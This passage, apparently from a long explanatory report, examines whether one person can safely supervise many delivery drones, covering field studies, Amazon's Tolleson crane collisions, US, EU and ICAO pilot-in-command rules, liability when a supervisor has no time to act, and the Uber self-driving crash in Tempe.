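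This is impressive evidence that one person can direct a very large group of robots outdoors, in bad weather and with unreliable equipment. It is weaker evidence about whether an ordinary supervisor could keep 100 drones safe over a suburb. There were only two commanders, and both had helped build the system and used it for several hours every week. The researchers could not use an eye tracker with the headset, so they estimated visual workload, probably a large part of this job, using an average from a model of a different task.

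The commander also had help protecting the robots. Team members in the field acted as safety spotters, changed batteries and talked by walkie-talkie. On one windy day, drones began falling just after launch, while the commander's display was receiving no data from them. Team members asked the commander to bring the drones back, but the commander couldn't send the order until the data returned, about six minutes after launch. By the four questions for meaningful oversight, the commander knew about the problem, with other people's help, but had no working command. A delivery company's lone supervisor, without spotters, might not have known about the problem at all.

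One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose which drones to launch. Real and simulated drones were mixed together, and launching a real one by mistake could have hurt people nearby, so the commander had to pick out the simulated drones one by one. Workload depended heavily on whether the automation could handle the details, as it did in the Wing trials.

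Adams's public comments were more cautious than the paper's "Yes!". In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, she called the work a first step towards getting data on large delivery fleets and said it was not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

ASSURE, an alliance of universities, carried out the other project, A26, for the FAA. Its final report, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), presents a computer model of one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones and describes 38 unexpected events and 10 distractions that such a person might face. The original plan included a simulation with human participants, but a revision in September 2021 replaced it with more computer modelling, so A26 can't confirm that real people can cope with 100 drones.

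Its literature review found little other evidence. The researchers examined about 100 papers, in which people supervised 2 to 20 vehicles. Most described simulations without realistic aircraft control, and none described a field study of missions like those companies plan to fly. Very few measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions or lost aircraft. The researchers concluded that the FAA needed answers to more questions before it could write substantial rules for one person supervising many drones.

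OFFSET, A26 and the Wing study support one another less than three separate projects normally would. Adams was the first author of each report, OFFSET and the Wing study estimated workload with similar methods, and the Wing study's formula takes its growth rate from the other two. If an independent team tested supervisors on individual drone failures, the results would add more evidence than a fourth workload study would.

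### Delivery counts and accident rates

Companies have far more experience than researchers. On the podcast The Vertical Space, Wing's Adam Woodworth said the company made more than 100,000 deliveries in one quarter from about 20 locations around Dallas, and that one pilot can oversee dozens of aircraft. He argued that the industry now has enough data to check its safety targets, and that the safest course is to fly more because drone deliveries replace car trips, which are riskier.

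He may be right about cars, and that would be a strong reason to allow the flights. But he is comparing a drone system with a car, and the comparison would hold even if the supervisor contributed nothing. Companies usually publish only the number of deliveries. To show that one person can safely oversee dozens of drones, they would have to publish how many flights they made at each ratio, how many needed help and how many drones they lost.

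The number of deliveries completed is weak evidence of how well supervisors handle problems that the software can't. If one flight in 100,000 has a problem that only a person can resolve, Wing's supervisors would have faced about ten such problems in more than one million deliveries, over years in which both the software and the ratio of aircraft to supervisors changed.

Even for the system as a whole, a company must make about three million flights without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate is below one per million flights. At 100,000 flights a quarter, that takes seven and a half years. Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to FLYING Magazine. At that pace, three million flights would take about two days, but one crash per million flights would mean 500 crashes a year.

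Amazon's drones have had several accidents. FLYING Magazine lists crashes during testing, two collisions with a crane in Arizona and a later incident in Waco, Texas, involving the same model, the MK30. The FAA is looking into the Waco incident, but the NTSB decided not to investigate it. Without a detailed public investigation, outsiders are unlikely to learn what the supervisor saw.

### Nine minutes between two collisions

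On October 1, 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, a suburb of Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. These were the first drone collisions reported to Tolleson police since Amazon began deliveries there in November 2024, according to DroneXL (2025). The flight data show that there was time to stop the second drone, although a police sergeant quoted in DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) said the drones were flying "back to back". The times below come from the NTSB's factual accounts of the two drones, which NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, reproduces.

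| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives to work on a roof |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstructions |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet from the crane |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 9:58:04 | It suddenly drops from about 200 feet |
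| 9:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with it |

Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the surrounding rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up after that day's morning scan, almost two hours before the first collision. Its operator estimated that it reached 197 feet, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet.

A supervisor had little chance of preventing the first collision. The drone hit the crane less than two minutes after setting off, and Amazon's check had found the route clear. The flight would have looked normal to the supervisor unless the drone detected and reported the crane, or the supervisor had some other view of the area.

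There was more time to prevent the second collision. The second drone left 7 minutes 22 seconds after the first drone's data stopped. That is almost 30 times the average of 15 seconds that pilots in NASA's experiment took to respond to a traffic alert. Even a supervisor as slow as the three who had still not reacted to the weather after more than five minutes might have been in time. After the second drone left, there were another 99 seconds to order it to turn back.

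The account of the second flight, also on NTSB Reports (2025), doesn't cover what the supervisors saw, how many drones each was watching or whether anyone tried to pause launches, so we can't conclude that a high ratio caused the collision. Someone watching only these two drones could have made the same mistake if the screen didn't show that the first had crashed.

A supervisor who saw the data stop might also have had good reason to hesitate. A lost radio link can look the same as a crash at first, and a drone that has lost its link may be flying home safely. But a supervisor can stop sending other drones along the same route without knowing which has happened. Software could close the route whenever a drone's data stops for more than, say, a minute, and keep it closed until a person reopens it. If dropouts that long affected one flight in 1,000, a hub with 1,150 deliveries a day would close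 a route about once a day.

The crane operator felt the first impact before the second drone left. The operator stopped work and was checking the damage when the second drone hit. A quick way for people on the ground to reach the supervisor might have saved that drone. A supervisor could probably have prevented only the second collision, but more frequent scans, or sensors that reliably detect cranes during flight, could have prevented both. *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Amazon resumed deliveries two days after the collisions.

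## Whom aviation law holds responsible for each flight

US law makes the pilot in command responsible for a flight, no matter how many other aircraft that person is watching. Each of the two Amazon drones that hit the crane in Tolleson had a pilot in command. The rule comes from crewed aviation, and the FAA has proposed replacing it for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight.

### The pilot in command

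Section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" an aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the operating rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the decision in writing if the FAA asks. The pilot therefore has the power to act as well as the responsibility. For example, a captain who thinks the aircraft must land now can land it, even if the airline or an air traffic controller prefers otherwise.

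This works well for someone sitting in the aircraft, who has only one aircraft to look after, can feel it shake, and is likely to be hurt if it crashes. The FAA writes in its explanation of the proposed Part 108, quoted by DroneXL, that drones "do not carry a responsible person" who could control the flight from on board.

On US domestic airline flights, the captain and a certificated dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight. The dispatcher then monitors its progress, usually along with several other flights. Dispatching is probably the closest established aviation job to supervising a fleet of drones, but every aircraft the dispatcher monitors also has a captain who may notice what the dispatcher misses.

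The FAA kept the role of pilot in command when it wrote Part 107, its 2016 rules for small drones. Section 107.19 gives a remote pilot in command the same direct responsibility and final authority. The remote pilot must also be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules, and must ensure that it poses no undue hazard if it goes out of control for any reason.

According to RotaryXC's *Remote PIC Responsibilities*, an unlicensed person may fly under Part 107 only if the remote pilot in command supervises directly and can immediately take control. Nobody could do that for 30 beginners at once. Supervising 30 automated drones is similar unless the software is much more reliable than a beginner, so the case for allowing it depends on that reliability.

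Part 107 also bars anyone from handling the controls of more than one drone at a time or acting as remote pilot in command of more than one (Code of Federal Regulations, section 107.35, *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*). The limit therefore covers a supervisor who never touches the controls.

### Thirty aircraft under a waiver

The FAA can waive the one-aircraft limit for an applicant who shows that the operation would be safe. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame flew swarms of small drones under such a waiver, according to the Drone Response Lab's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. But the FAA cannot waive section 107.19 under Part 107, so a waiver lets one person supervise more aircraft without reducing that person's responsibility for any of them.

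The large delivery companies mostly fly under Part 135, the rules for smaller air carriers, with exemptions from requirements that don't make sense for drones. The pilot in command has the responsibility set out in section 91.3 unless an exemption changes it.

If someone with a Part 107 waiver supervises 30 drones at a time, each on a 20-minute flight, that person is the remote pilot in command of 90 flights an hour, or 720 in an eight-hour shift. A new flight begins every 40 seconds, and before each one the remote pilot must check that the drone is in a safe condition, that its control link works and that it has enough power. A remote pilot who did this personally would have at most 40 seconds for each drone and no time to watch the others. In practice, the remote pilot has to rely on software and ground crews for most of the checking but remains responsible for the result.

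Some duties depend on what the remote pilot knows. Under section 107.15, a person may not continue a flight if they know, or have reason to know, that the drone is no longer safe to fly. If a drone drifts towards a crane but its symbol on the map stays on the planned route, the supervisor has no reason to know and probably hasn't broken this rule. If the map shows the drift while the supervisor is dealing with another drone's failing battery, the answer is less clear, because the information was on the screen but the supervisor had a good reason to be looking elsewhere. Section 107.19 contains no similar allowance for what the remote pilot could have known.

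The waiver could also make an employee responsible for choices the company might have made, such as the software, the screens and the number of people on each shift. According to DRONELIFE (2025), waivers for company-wide operations had to be in one person's name, and so became that person's responsibility and liability.

Companies also had practical objections to this system. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the uncrewed-vehicle industry's trade association, AUVSI, describes a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" that made it hard for companies to expand.

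### Responsibility under Part 108

The FAA's (2025) Part 108 proposal, published on August 7, 2025, would end new Part 107 waivers for flying beyond visual line of sight and move most of the responsibility for those flights from individuals to companies. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), the organisation that operates the drones would be primarily responsible for safety and compliance. The FAA calls this organisation the "operator", a word that some delivery companies use for the person at the screen.

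The proposal would divide the work as follows.

| | Main duties | What the FAA would require |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Compliance, staffing, training and records | A permit or certificate |
| Operations supervisor | Final authority over all the company's drones | Suitable training, experience or expertise, but no pilot's certificate |
| Flight coordinator | Watching flights and intervening | Five hours' experience on the model, but no pilot's certificate |
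| Manufacturer | Testing the drones and writing their operating instructions | A declaration that the drones meet accepted standards |

The FAA describes the operations supervisor, in text quoted by DroneXL, almost as it describes a pilot in command. The supervisor would answer directly for the safety and security of every drone the company flies, not just one aircraft, and would have "the final authority" over them all.

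One person could not exercise that authority flight by flight. The proposed rules would limit staff to 50 working hours a week. A delivery hub open from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day operates for 105 hours a week, so a single operations supervisor would be off duty for more than half of them. The supervisor would exercise control mostly through decisions made beforehand, such as when coordinators must stop launches and how many drones each may watch. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory involvement, which can give the supervisor control of the fleet but not of a particular drone drifting towards a crane.

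Pilot Institute, a drone-training company, describes the flight coordinator's role as "tactical oversight" and compares it to that of a traditional pilot in command. But the coordinator would not have final authority, so a company would need to say in advance which decisions a coordinator could make alone. In Tolleson, the second drone took off seven minutes after the first collision. A coordinator who had to find the operations supervisor before stopping launches could easily have lost much of that time.

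The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says companies would still have to record the staff assigned to each flight, along with its date, time and duration. Those records would show how many aircraft each coordinator had at any moment, which companies rarely publish. For example, a coordinator listed on 30 simultaneous flights would have a ratio of 1:30. But the data companies would routinely report to the FAA, such as flight hours and malfunctions, do not appear to include staff names, so the FAA might have to request the records to calculate the ratio.

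A permit would let a company operate up to 100 active delivery drones, but only over areas below a certain population density. This limit applies to the company's fleet, so it would still allow one coordinator to watch all 100. According to Pilot Institute, a company would instead need a certificate to fly within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people. A suburb with 3,000 residents per square mile has about 2,400 people within half a mile of a typical point, so many suburban delivery companies would probably need a certificate. To get one, they would have to set up a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks, reducing them and checking that the changes worked.

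### A limit on aircraft without a number

The proposal would also limit how many aircraft a flight coordinator may supervise. In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, the aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) writes that companies must not assign a coordinator "more aircraft than can be safely managed under normal and emergency conditions". Elsewhere she summarises this provision, section 108.210(b), as forbidding coordinators to manage more aircraft than they can safely handle "as assessed by FAA-approved standards".

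If the duty falls only on the company, the company must choose a safe ratio of drones to coordinators. If it also falls on the coordinator, that employee would have to refuse an assignment that was too large, perhaps at the busiest time of day. Even a coordinator free to reduce the number of drones would need time to do it. If someone watching 50 drones on 20-minute flights stopped all launches, about 25 would still be in the air ten minutes later.

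The company would not choose the ratio of aircraft to coordinators on its own. Pilot Institute reports that manufacturers would have to state the ratio in their operating instructions, and the FAA says it would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. A manufacturer knows how often its drones need help, but it may not know how heavy helicopter traffic is over Dallas or what other work a company gives its coordinators. Its ratio therefore makes more sense as an upper limit than as proof that it is safe everywhere.

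Whether anyone could test compliance depends on what "emergency" means. No coordinator can save a drone that loses all power at 400 feet, so if the duty covered every emergency, the permitted number of drones would be zero. If it covered only one failing battery at a time, a coordinator might manage 50. If it covered a gust front that forces the whole fleet to land, the coordinator in the earlier example, without a command to land every drone at once, could land only 14 in time.

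A testable version of the duty would therefore specify the emergencies, how many aircraft each one affects and what the coordinator has to achieve. The FAA could then watch a drill at the proposed ratio and see whether coordinators succeeded. Without these details, the duty might be enforced mainly after accidents, when it is easy to blame any lost drone on the coordinator having too many, even if the ratio was not the cause. For example, a lower ratio would probably not have prevented the first Tolleson collision.

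The NASA-sponsored working group found that the number of aircraft one person can safely supervise differs between operations, which gives the FAA a reason not to write a single number into the rule. But the proposal does set numerical limits on working time, even though people tire at different rates. According to DroneXL, it allows at most 14 hours on duty in a day and 50 in a week, and requires at least ten hours of continuous rest before a shift. An inspector can check these limits from a timesheet, although meeting them doesn't show that someone is alert. The FAA could similarly combine a general duty with a specific ratio of aircraft to supervisors approved for each operation.

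### The deadline of December 7

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication to issue a final rule, so the deadline is December 7, 2026. The FAA missed an earlier deadline set by an executive order, which DLA Piper calculated as April 2, 2026. On December 3, Ryan reported that the final rule was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations.

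The final rule may divide responsibility differently. When the FAA reopened the proposal for comments in January 2026, it asked about right-of-way and the electronic signals that make aircraft visible to one another, according to the notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. It did not ask specifically about the roles of supervisors and coordinators, which is weak evidence that it was more certain about them.

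Nilsson expects current waivers and exemptions to remain valid during a transition period, after which companies would have to comply with Part 108. Industry associations complained that the proposal lacked a clear route for companies already flying under waivers and asked the FAA to consider those companies' safety records (DLA Piper, 2025). During such a transition, two people doing the same job at different companies could have different legal responsibilities, one as pilot in command and the other as flight coordinator.

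### A pilot who remains able to intervene

European Union law places duties on both the company and the person supervising the flight. Regulation 2019/947, the main EU regulation on drone operations, requires the company to establish procedures, make sure its staff are competent and designate a remote pilot for each flight. During the flight, the remote pilot must avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft and end the flight if continuing could endanger people or property. These rules apply to the "specific" category, which covers most flights beyond visual line of sight and usually requires authorisation based on a risk assessment.

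The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, defines a remote pilot as the person responsible for conducting the flight safely. When the drone flies automatically, the pilot does this by monitoring its course and "remaining able to intervene and change its course at any time". This comes closer to a definition of meaningful oversight than the American rule, because the pilot must remain able to change the outcome.

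It is less clear how the definition applies to a fleet. A supervisor with 50 drones may be able to change the course of any one at any time, but not all 50 at once. If two need help, the supervisor's ability to intervene in the second depends on how long the first takes. The definition is in the singular, so it seems to require an ability to intervene in each flight. Someone could argue that a working command button satisfies this, or that the supervisor must also be able to notice the problem and press the button in time.

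EU law has a separate category for autonomous operations, in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The company then doesn't have to designate a remote pilot, but it must assign a remote pilot's tasks to somebody. A fleet under nominal oversight has a remote pilot who can send commands, so it probably doesn't count as autonomous, but that person may act too late to help in most emergencies. The remote pilot would then still have personal duties that only the software could reliably fulfil.

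Britain kept Regulation 2019/947 after leaving the EU and has since amended its version, which still distinguishes the operator from the remote pilot. Britain's Air Navigation Order also forbids anyone to "recklessly or negligently cause or permit an aircraft to endanger" people or property. The word "permit" could cover a manager who assigned far too many drones to one person, although a prosecutor would have to show that the decision was reckless or negligent.

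Australia also puts duties on both the company and the pilot. A commercial drone company generally needs an operator's certificate and a chief remote pilot, who supervises the company's other pilots and makes sure its operations comply with the rules. The remote pilot remains responsible for conducting each flight safely. Swoop Aero got permission as a company for one pilot to fly five drones, but each pilot was still responsible for the safety of all five.

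### International flights from November 2026

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that countries put into their own law. A new part of Annex 6, its rules on aircraft operations, covers international flights by remotely piloted aircraft and was due to apply from November 26, 2026. Countries began preparing earlier. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, for example, published its national standards for such flights, *Operation of Aircraft Part IV*, in February 2025.

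The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) keeps the role of pilot in command for remotely piloted aircraft. The company that operates the aircraft designates a remote pilot in command, who is in charge of the safe conduct of the flight. ICAO distinguishes remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones, in which no pilot can intervene, and has developed its standards for the remotely piloted kind.

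These standards have little direct effect on a drone delivering food within a suburb, which never leaves the country, but they matter more for large cargo aircraft. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, an aircraft without a pilot on board needs special permission to fly over another country. If Part 108 becomes final in its proposed form, the United States will let domestic drones fly without a pilot in command, while international flights will still need one. The two rules can coexist because they cover different aircraft in different airspace, but a company could not assume that a supervision system approved for domestic drones would be acceptable for international flights.

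### Arguments for naming a person

A personal licence gives the supervisor a reason to disagree with the company. Pilots who accept an unsafe assignment can lose their certificates, and pilots who refuse one can point to a legal duty. Flight coordinators would have no FAA certificate to lose, so if a company pressed them to take on ten more drones, their main personal concern might be keeping their jobs, which would be a reason to agree.

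Certification would also let outsiders check what a company's coordinators know. In comments reported by DroneXL (2025), Pilot Institute pointed out that airline dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training at FAA-approved facilities, while Part 108 has no comparable standardised test for flight coordinators. Pilot Institute sells training for drone pilots, so it has an interest in stricter requirements, but the comparison is fair because both jobs involve watching several flights from the ground. Coordinators may not need 200 hours, though, because dispatchers plan long passenger flights and much of what they learn would be useless for a 20-minute delivery.

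The evidence that being in charge makes people more attentive is weaker. In Casner and Schooler's simulator study, pilots' minds wandered about half as often when they were flying as when they were monitoring. But the two roles involved different tasks, and the pilots in both were professionals who could lose their licences, so the result doesn't show that making a monitor legally responsible would have the same effect. After someone has watched a quiet screen for an hour, a legal threat may work no better than the urging that failed in Mackworth's experiments.

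### Arguments for holding the company responsible

The company chooses the supervision ratio and gets most of the savings from using fewer supervisors. Suppose a hub keeps 50 drones in the air for 105 hours a week and pays supervisors $40 an hour. At 1:10 it needs five supervisors at a time, and at 1:50 it needs one, which saves $160 an hour, or about $870,000 a year. If the law holds only the supervisor responsible, the company keeps the savings while one employee is responsible for five times as many flights. If the company is responsible, it has to weigh the savings against the risk.

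The company can also fix problems that a supervisor can't, by buying a better sensor, adding an alarm for strong wind, shortening shifts or putting a second person on duty. A supervisor whose map doesn't show a navigation error can report the problem afterwards, but being personally responsible for the flight won't help them see the error.

Company responsibility has its own weakness, because many people contribute to a decision and each may assume that someone else has checked it. The manufacturer might calculate a ratio of aircraft to coordinators from the software's failure rate, assuming that coordinators have no other work. The company might accept that ratio but also ask its coordinators to answer customers' calls. The operations supervisor could satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition only if they knew enough about the software to question the manufacturer's ratio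 and had the authority to lower it.

The two kinds of responsibility are compatible if the law holds the person and the company each responsible for what they control. A flight coordinator can reasonably answer for arriving rested, following procedures, responding to alerts and reporting a workload that is too high. The company can answer for how many drones the coordinator supervises and whether alerts arrive in time. European law comes fairly close to this arrangement, although it still requires the remote pilot to avoid collisions, which may be impossible at high ratios of drones to pilots. Part 108 could come closer if the final rule gave coordinators an explicit right to refuse additional aircraft and required companies to record each refusal, so that the FAA could see when coordinators thought the ratio was too high.

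## Liability when the supervisor could not have prevented the accident

Aviation law can make someone responsible for a flight without settling who pays or who is punished if it injures someone. Courts mostly decide this with rules that apply to any accident, and those rules differ on whether it is a defence that nobody could have acted in time.

Suppose a supervisor has 40 delivery drones in the air. While the supervisor is finding a place to land one that has a failing battery, another drone, hovering over a garden, starts to sink. An alert sounds, but the supervisor misses it. Twenty seconds later the drone hits and injures a woman below.

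If the drone needs 7 of those seconds to receive a command and move clear, the supervisor has 13 seconds to respond. With the response times assumed for the earlier head-on encounter, which average 15 seconds, a supervisor with nothing else to do would save the woman about 46 per cent of the time. A supervisor busy with the battery would almost never save her.

| Route | Against whom | Is lack of time a defence? |
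|---|---|---|
| Licence action | Supervisor | Only in part |
| Negligence | Supervisor | Usually |
| Employer's liability for its staff | Company | Yes, if it clears the supervisor |
| Negligence in setting the ratio | Company | No, and it may help the claim |
| Product liability | Manufacturer | No |
| Strict liability for damage on the ground | Usually the owner or operator | No |
| Criminal charges | Supervisor or managers | Usually for the supervisor, less so for managers |

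### Claims against the supervisor

The FAA can suspend or revoke a remote pilot's certificate for careless or reckless flying without proving that the carelessness caused an injury. A supervisor who was watching a film when the alert sounded could lose the certificate even if nobody could have stopped the drone. A supervisor who was dealing with a failing battery has a much better defense, because a careful person would have been doing the same. But the pilot-in-command rule covers all 40 flights, so the FAA could argue that agreeing to supervise so many was itself careless. Suspension and revocation would not apply to flight coordinators under the proposed Part 108.

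To win a negligence claim, the woman must show that the supervisor took less care than a reasonable person in the same job, and that this caused her injury. American civil courts generally require her to show that each point is more likely than not. Even if the supervisor had been free and had ignored the alert, a normal response would have had a 46 per cent chance of helping, slightly too low to meet that standard. A court would also want evidence about this particular supervisor and alert. A supervisor who usually responds within eight seconds would have a weaker defence than a slower one, because their normal response would have been more likely to help.

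An earlier mistake can defeat the defence that the supervisor had too little time to prevent the accident. A supervisor who had muted the alarm an hour before, or had broken company rules by taking over a colleague's 20 drones, would have partly caused the lack of time.

### Claims against the company

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. The woman would probably sue the company anyway, since it has more money than the supervisor and is more likely to have insurance. But this liability depends on the employee having been negligent. If the job was impossible and the supervisor did everything a reasonable person could have done, the supervisor was not negligent, and the woman's claim against the company on this basis fails.

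She can also claim that the company was negligent in assigning 40 drones to one person. The supervisor's inability to respond then supports her case. She still has to show that a lower ratio would probably have prevented the injury, which is hard. Suppose four supervisors had shared the 40 drones, with ten each. There is a 77 per cent chance that the drone with the failing battery and the drone that sank would have had different supervisors. The second supervisor, if free, would then have had a 46 per cent chance of responding in time. The combined chance is about 35 per cent, so the lower ratio probably wouldn't have prevented her injury.

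With 30 seconds of warning instead of 20, the same calculation gives about 66 per cent, which makes her claim about the ratio much stronger. The ratio is therefore most likely to matter in court when a free supervisor would have had enough time but a busy one would not.

Courts also consider what a precaution would have cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Three more supervisors at $40 an hour would cost $120 an hour. Forty drones on 20-minute flights make 120 flights an hour, so the extra cost is $1 a flight. If one flight in a million injured someone in this way and the lower ratio prevented 35 per cent of those injuries, the extra supervisors would be worth the money under Hand's test only if an injury cost more than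 about $2.9 million. Counting the other accidents they would prevent lowers that figure.

She could more easily argue that the company should have taken a cheaper precaution. If it could have programmed the drone to climb whenever it sank unexpectedly, at almost no cost per flight, its failure to do so would be difficult to defend. The company might reply that the FAA had approved its ratio of aircraft to supervisors. In most US states, following the rules is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it.

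### Liability without negligence

Some laws make a company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. In Britain, the owner of an aircraft is generally liable for injuries it causes on the ground, without proof of negligence, and Australia has a similar law. Under such laws, the woman would need to show little more than that the drone hit her. The supervisor's response time would matter only if the company later argued with its insurer or the manufacturer over who should pay. Most US states require proof of negligence for damage on the ground.

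American product liability law can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of negligence, but it generally covers only businesses that sell or distribute products. A delivery company that builds and flies its own drones may never have sold one, so it could fall outside these rules even though it designed both the drone and the supervisor's job.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, closes this gap by including anyone who makes a product for their own use. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from December 9. Member states have until December 9 to put the Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older drones stay under the previous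 rules, so one supervisor could be watching drones covered by different rules.

Software counts as a product in its own right, which would include the drone's flight software and the program that shows alerts to the supervisor. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It can't use that defence if the defect came from software under its control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. It still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

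The Directive also makes the woman's case easier to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. A drone that sinks onto someone in calm weather would be a good example. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the flight log and the number of drones on the supervisor's screen. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. The company can still try to rebut either presumption.

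Under the Directive, a third party's act or omission does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. The manufacturer would owe the woman the full amount even if the supervisor had seen the alert and ignored it, though national law may let it recover some of the money from others.

A lawyer could also argue that the ratio of drones to supervisors made the drone defective. Courts must consider a product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. If the manufacturer's instructions allowed 40 drones per supervisor but the drone's alerts needed an answer within 13 seconds, the product arguably relied on a response that could not reasonably be expected of a supervisor. This argument is untested, and the company could answer that people are entitled to expect a safe drone regardless of staffing.

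The Directive doesn't cover harm caused only by human error. If the drone worked perfectly and the supervisor ordered it to land on the woman, she would need to sue for negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI was involved, then withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over bringing back AI liability rules.

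### Criminal charges

Criminal negligence usually requires a much more serious failure than a civil claim does, and the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A supervisor who was doing the job properly and had no time to act should have a strong defence. Managers may not have as strong a defence, because they had months to consider how many drones one person could watch.

In a comparable case in 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company Skyguide of negligent homicide. Three received suspended prison sentences and one was fined. Two aircraft had collided over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated, and maintenance work had put some of the equipment out of use. The controller never stood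 trial because a man who had lost his family in the collision killed him in 2004.

The managers were not watching the radar and could not have separated the two aircraft that night, but they could have changed how the night shift worked. The same reasoning would apply to a manager who kept assigning 40 drones to one person after urgent alerts had gone unanswered in tests.

### The moral crumple zone

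Public blame and legal liability can fall on different parties. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the person nearest an accident to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, that person protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to take over. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever a pilot took the correct action and lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

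According to Elish, certification rules contributed to this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

The same could happen to the supervisor of 40 drones. The flight log would record when the alert sounded and that the supervisor didn't respond. If the company counted every alert that sounded as a success, it would conclude that its software had worked and the supervisor had failed, even though 20 seconds was too short for most people to respond.

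Elish also gives an example in which the operators did not take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians couldn't tell from the machine that anything had gone wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiry. People tend to blame the operator when the press covers an accident immediately and the operator had some sign of trouble. A supervisor whose screen looked normal may therefore get more sympathy than one who received a useless alert. A company could shift blame onto its supervisors by adding alerts that come too late to help.

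Elish writes about cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She suggests the two are connected because perceptions of fault can influence official reports, and people who think an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish applies the idea to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on March 18, 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary.

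The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time it changed the label, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the danger was a false alarm, and not to apply emergency braking if that could no longer prevent the crash.

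Vasquez looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. She had put a phone at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked in that direction for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads during the trip.

The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB therefore named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It described her distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency about automation.

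The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. When Uber's software was driving, it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar systems interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided her in 17. In the other three, it slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one watching the road and one making notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Supervisors rarely checked the videos of drivers, although between April 2017 and February 2018 the company had identified 18 drivers who broke its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in the car and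 installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber faced no criminal charge. The county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a letter of March 4, 2019, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the driver "would or should have seen". Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

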